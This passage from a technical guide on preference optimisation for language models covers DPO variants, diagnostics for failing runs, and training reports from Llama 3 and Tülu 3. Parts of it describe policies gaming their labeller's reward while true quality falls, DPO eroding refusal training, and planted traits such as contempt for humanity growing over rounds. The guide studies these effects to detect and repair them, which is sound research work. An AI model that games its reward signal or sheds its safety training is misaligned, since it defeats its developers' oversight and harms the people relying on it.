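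The new formula gives a very different result from DPO when an answer's reward is high. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and an answer's reward is 1 point above that of an answer whose probability is unchanged. DPO's solution makes the better answer 22,026 times as likely as before, provided its probability stays below 1. The new formula makes it 8.8 times as likely. For answers that become less likely, $z$ is small and $\log z$ dominates, so the method pushes rejected answers down much as DPO does.

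The loss is still computed only on the answers in the dataset, but with the new formula the implicit reward needs a much larger error before it does harm. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's implicit reward has to be wrong by about 1.4 for an answer's probability to rise from one in a million to 90 per cent. With the new formula, it would have to be wrong by about 90,000.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with this method, the number of pairs needed to compete with a given good policy depends on how well the data covers that policy alone, so the method does not need the global coverage that DPO needs. They also prove that a popular alternative, DPO with an added likelihood term for good answers, does not give this guarantee for general policies. The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, and they show that no method can achieve it without such an assumption.

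The experiment compares the method with DPO on Reddit summaries, but not with training on new answers. The method suits a developer who has to train for a long time on a fixed dataset and is mainly worried about over-optimisation. However, the policy will also move less towards good answers that the reference model rarely gives.

### Preference distillation

The remaining offline methods keep the weights unchanged and improve the labels. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhou and Cai argue that much of iterative DPO's advantage comes from its separate reward model. When they trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs, the reward model's probabilities were closer to the true ones. When they flipped labels at random, the DPO policy could memorise the false labels, but the reward model could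 not.

Their method, DP3O, passes the reward model's knowledge to the policy without generating anything. It first trains a reward model on the offline pairs, then has it estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the recorded choice is right. The policy trains towards a mixture of that estimate and the original label:

$$\tilde p=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p,\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\tilde p\,\log\sigma(m)-(1-\tilde p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

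where $m$ is the DPO margin. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary DPO.

If $\hat p=0.7$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the target $\tilde p$ is 0.76. The gradient is proportional to $\tilde p-\sigma(m)$, so training on the pair widens the margin $m$ only until it reaches 1.15, and narrows it if it goes higher. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin even for a doubtful pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a larger reward model in the role of human judge. The win rates below average comparisons against the fine-tuned model's answers and the dataset's chosen answers:

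| Method | Win rate | With 30% of labels flipped | With 45% flipped | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| Reward distillation | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

The paper describes DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but with clean labels DP3O closed only half of the gap, in 42 per cent less time. It did better than iterative DPO when labels were noisy. Iterative DPO turns every judgement from its reward model into a definite label, including the wrong ones, whereas DP3O keeps the reward model's uncertainty.

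On UltraFeedback, DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 15.1 to 17.6 for Mistral 7B and from 18.2 to 19.3 for Llama 3 8B. The second gain is small and could be due to chance. The method does not adjust for where the answers came from or how old they are, so there is no reason to expect it to correct mistakes that do not appear in the data.

### Reward distillation

Reward distillation, in the second row of that table, is the older relative of DP3O. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, have the policy reproduce differences in score instead of probabilities:

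$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}=\Big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_1)-\ell_\theta(y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

If one answer scores 0.5 higher than the other and $\beta=0.1$, the training target is a gap of 5 between their log-ratios. IPO also uses a squared loss, but its target is the same for every pair, however close the two answers are. The reward model scores each answer once, before training, and the pairs need no human labels.

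The method depends on a good reward model, so Fisch and colleagues describe a pessimistic version that uses several plausible reward models and maximises the policy's improvement under the least favourable one. They found that distillation, especially the pessimistic version, clearly beat DPO and IPO when the preference data was biased, and did about as well as they did when it was not.

In theory, the loss leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning if the answers are diverse enough, but fixed datasets rarely have that coverage. In the Pythia test above, reward distillation scored 8 points below iterative DPO.

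### Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony

The same idea extends to runs that do generate new answers. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, describe a system, TBA, in which most GPUs write and score answers continuously while one trains on a growing store of them. Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimal policy gives an equation that has to hold for every answer, whoever wrote it. The trajectory balance loss is the squared error in that equation:

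$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}}=\Big(\log Z(x)+\ell_\theta(y)-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)^2$$

TBA estimates $\log Z(x)$ as the average of $r/\beta-\ell_\theta$ over several answers to the same prompt. With two answers per prompt, the loss equals the reward distillation loss divided by $4\beta^2$. Some TBA experiments used 20 answers per prompt, which makes the estimate less noisy.

The loss has no importance weights, and the store only has to hold each answer, its score and the age of the policy that generated it. Age still matters, so the trainer draws some answers from the newest batch and the rest from anywhere in the store, with a preference for high scores. When Bartoldson and colleagues drew 40 per cent of answers from the newest batch, the win rate on Reddit summaries was 67 per cent. It was 82 per cent when they drew half from the newest batch, and 80 per cent when they drew 60 per cent.

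With a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy, TBA's best win rate was 86 per cent, the same as PPO's and close to online DPO's 85. On the same number of GPUs, it was about five times as fast as asynchronous online DPO. The conference version by Bartoldson and colleagues extends the tests to models as large as Qwen2.5 7B and again reports speedups of four times or more. TBA is therefore a good way to use answers of mixed age, but it saves waiting time while generating more answers than the methods it replaces.

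### Ultra-DPO

*Ultra-DPO*, from November 2026, also generates answers, and adds them to ordinary DPO on human-labelled pairs. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, score the new answers with the policy's own implicit reward, so the method needs no separate reward model. The quantity that training maximises is

$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\underbrace{\beta_1\,\ell_\theta(y)}_{\text{reward, held constant}}-\;\beta_2\,\ell_\theta(y)\Big]$$

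where $\beta_1$ is also the DPO loss's own $\beta$. The gradient of the added term equals $\lambda(\beta_1-\beta_2)$ times the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model. The best results came with $\beta_1>\beta_2$, which means that the term rewards the policy for moving further away from the reference, in whatever direction it has already begun to move.

This has the opposite sign to the KL penalty in Song and colleagues' HyPO, which also improved on DPO. The two projects used different models and settings, so the better sign may depend on how far plain DPO drifts. With $\beta_2$ close to zero, He and colleagues saw the KL divergence rise sharply and the win rate fall.

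They trained Qwen2.5 7B on two datasets and had GPT-5.2 compare the results with the fine-tuned starting model:

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness data | UltraFeedback, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Online DPO | 81.7 | 69.3 |
| Online IPO | 83.4 | 74.6 |
| RLOO | 84.6 | 70.6 |
| GRPO | 81.6 | 73.3 |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8 | 77.9 |

Ultra-DPO scored highest on both datasets, and on the first it beat every other method even with half of the human labels. This is surprising given the earlier evidence that the implicit reward is inaccurate on new answers. Continued training on human pairs may keep the reward accurate enough, though He and colleagues acknowledge that it can still depend on superficial features. Online DPO did worse than offline DPO on the first dataset and only 0.6 points better on UltraFeedback. These results differ from most published comparisons,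 which suggests that the online runs could have done better. Ultra-DPO needs about as much computation as reinforcement learning, so it is an option for developers who can generate answers but have too few labels.

### Matching the correction to the data

The methods differ in what they correct and in what the developer has to keep or compute:

| Method | Mismatch it addresses | Needed beyond ordinary DPO or GRPO | Result against new answers |
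|---|---|---|---|
| VCPO | Older policy | Probabilities at generation, gradient sizes | About equal |
| WPO | Another model | Nothing stored | Worse for Llama 3, slightly better for Mistral |
| Humanline | Either | Repeated copying of the reference | Equal, if the answers are probable enough |
| Chi-squared | Drift away from the data | Nothing | Not compared |
| DP3O | None directly; improves labels | Reward model, one probability per pair | About half of the gain with clean labels |
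| Reward distillation | None directly; improves labels | Reward model, one score per answer | Well below iterative DPO |
| TBA | Older policy | Scores and ages, steady generation | About equal, and faster |
| Ultra-DPO | Drift away from the data | New answers at every update | Better than online DPO |

With a public dataset, a sensible first step is to compute the average token log-probability of its answers under the starting model. If most answers are fairly likely, WPO is the easiest change to try, while Humanline has the stronger result but needs more tuning. If many are unlikely, neither method will probably help much, and generating even a modest number of new answers should help more. Doubtful labels are a separate problem, and DP3O has the best evidence for handling them.

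A developer who generates answers in rounds should save each token's log-probability along with the text. For 160,000 answers of 300 tokens, at four bytes per number, this takes about 190 megabytes. The developer should recompute the values with the training software before the first update, so that differences between the generation and training software do not look like changes in the policy. Without these values, a developer who later suspects that a batch is stale would have to reload the old weights to check.

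## Recognising and repairing a failing run

A preference run can go wrong while its loss keeps falling, because the DPO loss depends only on how well the policy separates two stored answers. The common failures can be seen in the probability of the chosen answers, the length of new answers, evaluations by a judge not used in training, and changes in the variety and tone of answers between rounds.

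### The chosen answer becomes less likely

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, of which the dataset contains two:

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 30% | 20% |
| Rejected | 30% | 1% |
| Not in the data | 40% | 79% |

The log-ratio is $\log(0.2/0.3)=-0.41$ for the chosen answer and $-3.40$ for the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 0.30, so the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.555 and the policy ranks the pair correctly. But the policy also writes the chosen answer less often than before, and most of its answers are now ones nobody has judged.

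A plot of the margin doesn't show whether the chosen answer's log-probability is falling, so the developer should log the average log-probability of chosen and rejected answers separately. An early check can miss the fall. In a run that *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked, the chosen answer's log-probability rose slowly before declining, while the rejected answer's fell throughout.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To show how little it takes, they trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

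| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, and variants of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Variants of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |

The worst outcomes came from pairs whose chosen and rejected responses had similar meanings. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis, with *No* at $(1,0)$, *Never* at $(1.5,1)$ and *Yes*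 at $(-1,0)$. If *No* is chosen and *Never* is rejected, the direction is $(-0.5,-1)$, which changes the score of *No* by $-0.5$, of *Never* by $-1.75$ and of *Yes* by $+0.5$. *No* gains on *Never*, as intended, but *Yes* gains on both. Training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which raises the score of *No* directly, so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions of the chosen answer and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one:

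$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

If the two sums have lengths of 10 and 15, the score is 50 when they point the same way and $-100$ when they are perpendicular. Higher scores should mean more displacement. To test this, the researchers trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and became more likely in sets with low scores. Computing the scores takes one pass over the data and no training.

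They also found a case in which displacement undid safety training. Instruction-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B each generated two answers to every prompt in an unsafe set, and a judge preferred refusals. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant only to increase refusals, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama. The rate fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The pairs were the models' own samples, so generating fresh answers does not protect against this failure.

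### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland describe another mechanism in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. A model's next-token probabilities have to add up to 1, so pushing one option down pushes others up, but unevenly. A gradient step raises each remaining option's score in proportion to its current probability. The favourite gains the most, and less likely options can lose. They call this the *squeezing effect*. Here is one step with a learning rate of 1 that only pushes down the rejected option:

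| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 80% | 89.3% |
| Chosen | 10% | 5.5% |
| Another | 9% | 4.9% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The step lowers the rejected option's probability by less than one percentage point but cuts the chosen option's probability by almost half. If the rejected option had been the most likely, at 80 per cent, the same step would have raised the chosen option from 10 to 12.6 per cent. Pushing down an option therefore does the most damage when the policy already gives it a low probability.

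The table leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen option, which would outweigh the squeeze if both acted on the same set of probabilities. In real answers, they mostly act on different next-token probabilities because the chosen and rejected texts diverge. The downward push on the rejected text can also spread through the shared weights to predictions where nothing offsets it.

DPO reduces the weight of pairs it has already learned, but only slowly. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair whose log-ratios differ by 10 still has 54 per cent of its initial weight, although the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of 22,000. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, likewise attributes squeezing to rejected answers that are already easy to dismiss.

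In batch training, the risk of squeezing grows with every update on the same pairs, since the rejected answers keep getting less likely. Answers from other models pose this risk from the start because they are already unlikely under the model being trained. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that rejected answers in UltraFeedback had a typical token probability of about 0.15 under a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, compared with 0.76 for rejected answers that Mistral had written itself. But the two answers in a pair were also more alike when Mistral had written them, with an average sentence similarity of 0.86 compared with 0.64. Training on a model's own answers therefore reduces the risk of squeezing but increases the risk from near-identical pairs.

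A developer can diagnose a failing run by sorting the pairs twice, once by CHES score and once by the rejected answer's current log-probability. If the chosen answers lose probability mainly in pairs with high CHES scores, the data needs filtering. If they lose it mainly in pairs whose rejected answer has become very improbable, the policy has trained too long on these pairs, or the pairs came from a model too different from the policy.

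### Keeping the chosen answer probable

The simplest repair adds a term that rewards the policy for giving the chosen answer a high probability. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) uses it in this form, where $T_c$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{T_c}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

If the answers in the three-answer example are single tokens and $\alpha=0.5$, the total loss rises from 1.295 to 1.359 over the same change in probabilities, so training no longer favours that change. For a 300-token answer, dividing by the length makes the penalty for the same fall in probability 300 times smaller, so the term matters only when many tokens become noticeably less likely.

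DPO-Positive, from *Smaug* (2024), acts only when the chosen answer has dropped below its probability under the reference model. It subtracts a penalty inside the DPO margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_c)-\ell_\theta(y_r)-\lambda\max(0,\,-\ell_\theta(y_c))\big]\Big)$$

In the example, the gap between the log-ratios is 3.00 and the chosen answer's shortfall is 0.41. Any $\lambda$ above 7.4 gives the final state a higher loss than the starting one; with $\lambda=10$, the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.747. Models trained with DPO-Positive outperformed those trained with DPO on a wide range of datasets. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an open-weight model trained with DPO-Positive.

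*Smaug* links the fall in probability to pairs that differ by only a few words. Razin and colleagues also tested how much the wording differed, but this did not predict which pairs would cause displacement. A model can represent two refusals almost identically even when their wording is entirely different, so a filter that compares only wording will miss such pairs.

In the refusal experiment, filtering by CHES score and adding a likelihood term both prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. The filter kept the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals drop again. Filtering this strictly requires roughly 7 to 20 times as many pairs as the training run will use. Where the label has a clear meaning, as with refusals, dropping pairs in which both answers are of the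 same kind probably takes fewer resources, since those pairs had the highest scores.

The evidence for the likelihood term is mixed. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* found it necessary on school mathematics, where plain DPO lowered the chosen answers' log-probability. The term also beat plain DPO in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), from October. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit, and Shen and colleagues saw only a marginal one when they added it to DPO. Shi, Land and colleagues offer an explanation in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), where the term had little effect on performance when it barely changed the likelihood of the chosen answers. The term is therefore worth adding mainly when the log shows a harmful fall in that likelihood.

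Newer repairs change the optimiser or the penalty. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply and uses an optimiser that avoids them. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty from which DPO is derived with other divergences. Both take more work to adopt than a filter or an extra loss term.

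### When a falling probability is harmless

Some fall is unavoidable in the standard recipe. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the reference model has usually had supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, so these resemble samples from it. The average log-ratio of samples from the reference model is

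$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

which is never positive and falls as the policy moves away. In their experiments, the win rate rose at first while the chosen answers became less likely, then declined once the fall had gone past a certain point.

Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern in Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The best policies assigned a middling likelihood to the chosen answers. Policies that assigned a higher likelihood recalled facts better, while those that assigned a somewhat lower one wrote more varied answers and won more comparisons. A developer of a question-answering system should therefore tolerate a smaller fall in this likelihood than a developer of a general assistant.

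They also found two signs that the fall has gone too far, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. The first is that the entropy of these tokens starts to fall after rising. Suppose the chosen answer's token starts at 80 per cent and a rival at 20 per cent, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. As the chosen token loses probability to the rival, entropy rises to 1 bit when the two are equally likely, then falls as the rival becomes more likely. With DPO and IPO, the win rate often began to drop when entropy started to fall.

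The other sign is a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens. With a hinge loss, which stops pushing a pair apart once its margin is large enough, entropy kept rising but this total fell. The policy then sampled unlikely tokens more often, which can make answers switch language midway.

In mathematics, a fall in entropy alone doesn't show that a run is failing, because Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy fall sharply even in their successful runs. The direct test is to sample new answers to about 500 prompts and have an outside judge compare them with the starting model's. If the new answers are better, the lost probability moved to better answers. Prompts that call for refusals need a separate check, because they would barely affect the result of a general comparison.

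### Answers grow longer every round

Shen and colleagues studied growing length in iterative training with the Mistral model. After one round of DPO with the same small reward model, PairRM, as the labeller, the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

| Answers in the pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's | 20.8 | 16.4 | 1,623 |
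| Mistral's own | 23.7 | 25.2 | 2,198 |

Training on the model's own answers raised the plain win rate by 8.8 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 2.9. A gap like this is the clearest sign that a policy is winning by writing longer answers.

They then split a fixed number of pairs into different numbers of rounds. More rounds with less data in each gave a higher peak and steadier training, but also much longer answers. Very small rounds added little, so they settled on 20,000 pairs per round, or 78 updates in batches of 256.

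Fresher answers only partly explain the higher peak. Shen and colleagues also reset the reference model every round, which lets the policy move further and compounds any bias towards long answers in the labeller. The advantage of many rounds is not well established, since Rashidinejad and Tian's results are mixed.

Shen and colleagues suspect that the growth in length comes from forcing the policy to separate two good, similar answers that even the labeller can hardly rank. Their new objective takes the reference model's own preference into account. Let $s_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. DPO's margin is $\beta(s_\theta-s_{\text{ref}})$. The new loss, $\alpha$-DPO, is

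$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha\text{-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[s_\theta-(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.02 and 0.07 in their searches. Take $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$. If the reference model agrees with the labeller and $s_{\text{ref}}=40$, the pair's gradient weight at the start is proportional to 0.55 instead of DPO's 0.50. If it disagrees and $s_{\text{ref}}=-40$, the figure is 0.45. Training thus leans towards pairs on which the two agree.

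This also mildly discourages long answers. Longer answers have lower total log-probabilities, so the reference model tends to rank the chosen answer above the rejected one when the chosen answer is shorter. The correlation between $s_{\text{ref}}$ and the difference in length was $-0.47$.

The full method, AIPO (agreement-aware iterative preference optimisation), adds the likelihood term to $\alpha$-DPO, which on its own lowered the probability of both answers. AIPO gave better results at a given length than DPO or SimPO. SimPO produced the longest answers, although it averages over tokens, which is meant to discourage length.

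On AlpacaEval, Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% with AIPO, compared with 38.8% with SPPO (self-play preference optimisation), another iterative method that used the same prompts and labeller. AIPO's answers were also slightly shorter. The two methods were level on Arena-Hard. With Mistral 7B, AIPO scored only 1.1 points higher than SPPO on AlpacaEval and produced longer answers. These comparisons slightly favour AIPO because Shen and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best Arena-Hard score. Stronger starting models also generally had less trouble with length under plain DPO.

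Before changing the loss, a developer should count again, as in the pilot, how often the chosen answer is the longer one. If it is longer in well over half of the pairs, pairing answers of similar length removes the cause. Shen and colleagues suggested considering length when choosing pairs but did not test this. Rafailov and colleagues tested a length penalty in the DPO loss. The penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the win rate still fell when the policy moved too far from the reference model.

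### The judge's score rises while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by training a policy against a small reward model, with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO fails in the same way, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF with seven values of $\beta$ each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

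Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a small $\beta$, most runs peaked after a quarter of an epoch. Training for a full epoch and keeping the last checkpoint, as is common, would have missed the best policy. The 1B model deteriorated almost at once. IPO was the least prone to this decline, and with 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none.

Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly predicted the win rate among models of the same size. A formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning did fit. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and $a$ and $b$ estimated from the data, it is

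$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d=a/b-1$. If $a/b$ is 3, the peak is at $d\approx7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55. A developer who has trained the same model several times can use this fit to guess where to stop. It is less useful for a first run, because the estimate is poor until some checkpoints lie beyond the peak. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well.

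A developer who trains in rounds can also retrain the reward model on the latest answers, as Tu and colleagues did. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model was used in place of human labellers on 1,000 prompts per round. Over-optimisation decreased each round, though some remained after the fourth, and for most methods the gains levelled off after three.

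In experiments with small models trained with PPO, training each new reward model on the pooled preferences from all rounds clearly worked best. Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each round was robust, while policies that built on earlier ones often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to DPO. The advice to keep all the preference labels depends little on the training method, and the labels take almost no space to store.

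To detect the problem, a second judge must score the same new answers as the labeller. It should differ from the labeller in kind, for instance a large language model if the labeller is a small reward model, because two judges with the same bias would make the same mistakes. If the labeller's score rises while the second judge's win rate stalls or drops, the developer should return to the best earlier checkpoint. A larger $\beta$ or fewer updates in the next round will limit the drift, and retraining the reward model on pooled labels before that round addresses the cause.

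### A trait grows or variety shrinks over rounds

Training on a model's own answers might also strengthen its quirks, but in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, quirks mostly stayed level or faded under supervised fine-tuning. The paper planted traits such as superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone, and contempt for humanity in small Qwen and Llama models, then trained each new model on its predecessor's answers. When the models learned from free-standing documents instead of answers to prompts, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

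DPO was the exception. In each cycle, the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones, and training continued from the latest weights. Qwen3 4B's superstitious and mystical traits grew reliably over the cycles, in some runs until nearly every answer showed them. Its contempt for humanity grew moderately, and its tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew. Each cycle used only 40 to 160 pairs, in batches of two.

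Much of this drift comes from the labels. The experiment imitates users who always prefer the newest model, so every cycle rewards whatever distinguishes that model from the original. Labellers who were indifferent to a trait would not consistently push it in one direction. But many labellers have preferences about flattery, optimism or hedging, so those are the traits to watch.

Restarting each cycle from the original model prevented most of this growth. The only exception was training with a constant learning rate on a large dataset, where the growth stopped after the second cycle. Restarting also changed the reference model from the latest checkpoint to the original model, so it is unclear whether a fixed reference alone would have been enough. A developer who sees a trait growing can make both changes by training the original model on the pairs pooled from all rounds.

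A growing trait is easy to overlook, because the answers stayed coherent by the judge's scores in most DPO runs. Sentence length gave it away: sentences had become very short by the fourth cycle. Variety was a poor guide. The researchers measured it by the *branching factor*, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. With $M$ sampled answers of $T_m$ tokens each, it is

$$B=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{T_m}\log\pi_\theta(y^{(m)}\mid x)\right)$$

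The branching factor $B$ is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5. $B$ rose along with the trait, so the model was expressing the trait in more ways. $B$ dropped sharply only in the three runs whose answers became incoherent, all of which had a small $\beta$ and many pairs per cycle.

A falling branching factor is still worth logging, and a higher sampling temperature may restore some variety. Traits need a separate test, in which a judge scores the model's answers to a dozen or more everyday questions after each round. The questions should let the trait appear without asking for it. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* used 12 questions per trait and acknowledges that this is few.

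### What to log and when to stop

| Quantity | How often | Warning sign | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen and rejected answers, separately | Every 10 to 20 updates | Chosen answers fall and new answers get worse | Filter near-identical pairs, then add the likelihood term |
| Entropy and total probability of the ten likeliest tokens | Every 10 to 20 updates | Entropy turns downwards, or the total shrinks | Test the checkpoint from before the turn |
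| Length of new answers, and plain and length-controlled win rates | Four times per round | The plain rate rises much faster | Pair answers of similar length |
| Labeller's score, second judge's win rate and KL divergence from $\pi_0$ | Four times per round | The score rises while the win rate stalls | Return to an earlier checkpoint, raise $\beta$ |
| Refusals and benchmarks with known answers | Every round | A drop larger than twice its standard error | Stop and inspect the pairs |
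| Trait scores, sentence length and branching factor | Every round | Movement in one direction for two rounds | Restart from $\pi_0$ on pooled pairs |

Computing the DPO loss already produces the log-probabilities of the training pairs. It also helps to compute them on a few hundred held-out pairs, because a rise seen only on the training pairs may just be memorisation.

The following rules turn these measurements into decisions:

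1. Save the policy after each quarter of a round, and have the second judge compare its answers to 500 held-out prompts with those of the best checkpoint so far.
2. End the round if a checkpoint wins less than 45 per cent of these comparisons, or if two in a row fail to win half.
3. Keep the best checkpoint, even if it is the first.
4. Compare it with the previous round's policy on 500 prompts that played no part in choosing it.
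5. Start another round only if it wins at least 55 per cent of those comparisons with length controlled, and refusals, benchmarks and traits have held steady.

The thresholds of 45 and 55 per cent follow from the sample size, as in the earlier test of the refresh interval, and have not been tuned experimentally for this purpose. The fourth rule uses separate prompts because the highest of several noisy scores is usually an overestimate. Among four equally good checkpoints with independent errors, the highest measured win rate will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

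## Reports from open-weight models trained on collected batches

Developers who release a model's weights often also publish a report on its training. These reports cover larger models and longer pipelines than most of the experiments described so far. Large runs cost too much to repeat, so developers make many choices by judgement. They test others with an *ablation*, a comparison of runs that differ in one component. Developers trained all the models below on preference pairs they had collected beforehand.

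### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. In each round, people compared new answers, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. Meta then used the reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers to each prompt, fine-tuned the model on those answers, and applied DPO. Each round appears to have started again from the pretrained model, so later rounds had better data but did not build on the weights from earlier rounds.

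The two answers in each pair came from separate models, which Meta had trained with different data or methods. Some specialised in one area, such as programming. The answers were therefore close to what the policy would write without being strictly on-policy. People rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale, and Meta discarded the pairs whose chosen answer was only slightly or marginally better. As the models improved, Meta moved to harder prompts.

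Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data so far, but trained DPO mainly on the latest batches, from the best models of the previous rounds, because these answers were closer to what the current policy would write. Wolf and colleagues later found that pooled labels make the best reward models, which supports training the reward model on all the data. Meta gives no figures for the benefit of dropping older pairs from DPO, so that part rests on its own judgement.

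Two changes to the loss kept DPO stable. The first left out formatting tokens, the special markers that open or end a message. When they were included, the model sometimes repeated the end of its answer or stopped abruptly. Meta suspects this happened because the same marker occurs in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so DPO pushes its probability up in one and down in the other. If a marker comes before the two texts diverge, its terms cancel exactly. But the marker that ends an answer follows two different texts, so its terms don't cancel, and the policy can become too likely or too unlikely to stop.

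The second change was a likelihood term on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, to stop that answer's probability from falling. Meta also averaged the weights of models from several runs at each stage. Meta used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 10 to 50 times the rates in most of the experiments above. The high learning rate may be one reason why the run needed these measures.

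Meta also tried PPO and reports that DPO needed less compute at this scale and performed better, especially on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, such as a word limit. Meta gives no scores for this comparison, so it is hard to say how well it had tuned PPO.

In the supervised stage, training the 405B model on its own programming solutions did not help and sometimes made it worse. Its solutions became useful once Meta ran them through automatic checks, gave the model the error messages and kept only dialogues that ended in code that passed. About 20 per cent of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

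### Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, built Tülu 3 on Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models and published its data, code and weights. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues report in *Tülu 3* (2024) that they ran only one round of DPO. For each prompt, four models drawn from a pool wrote answers, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one.

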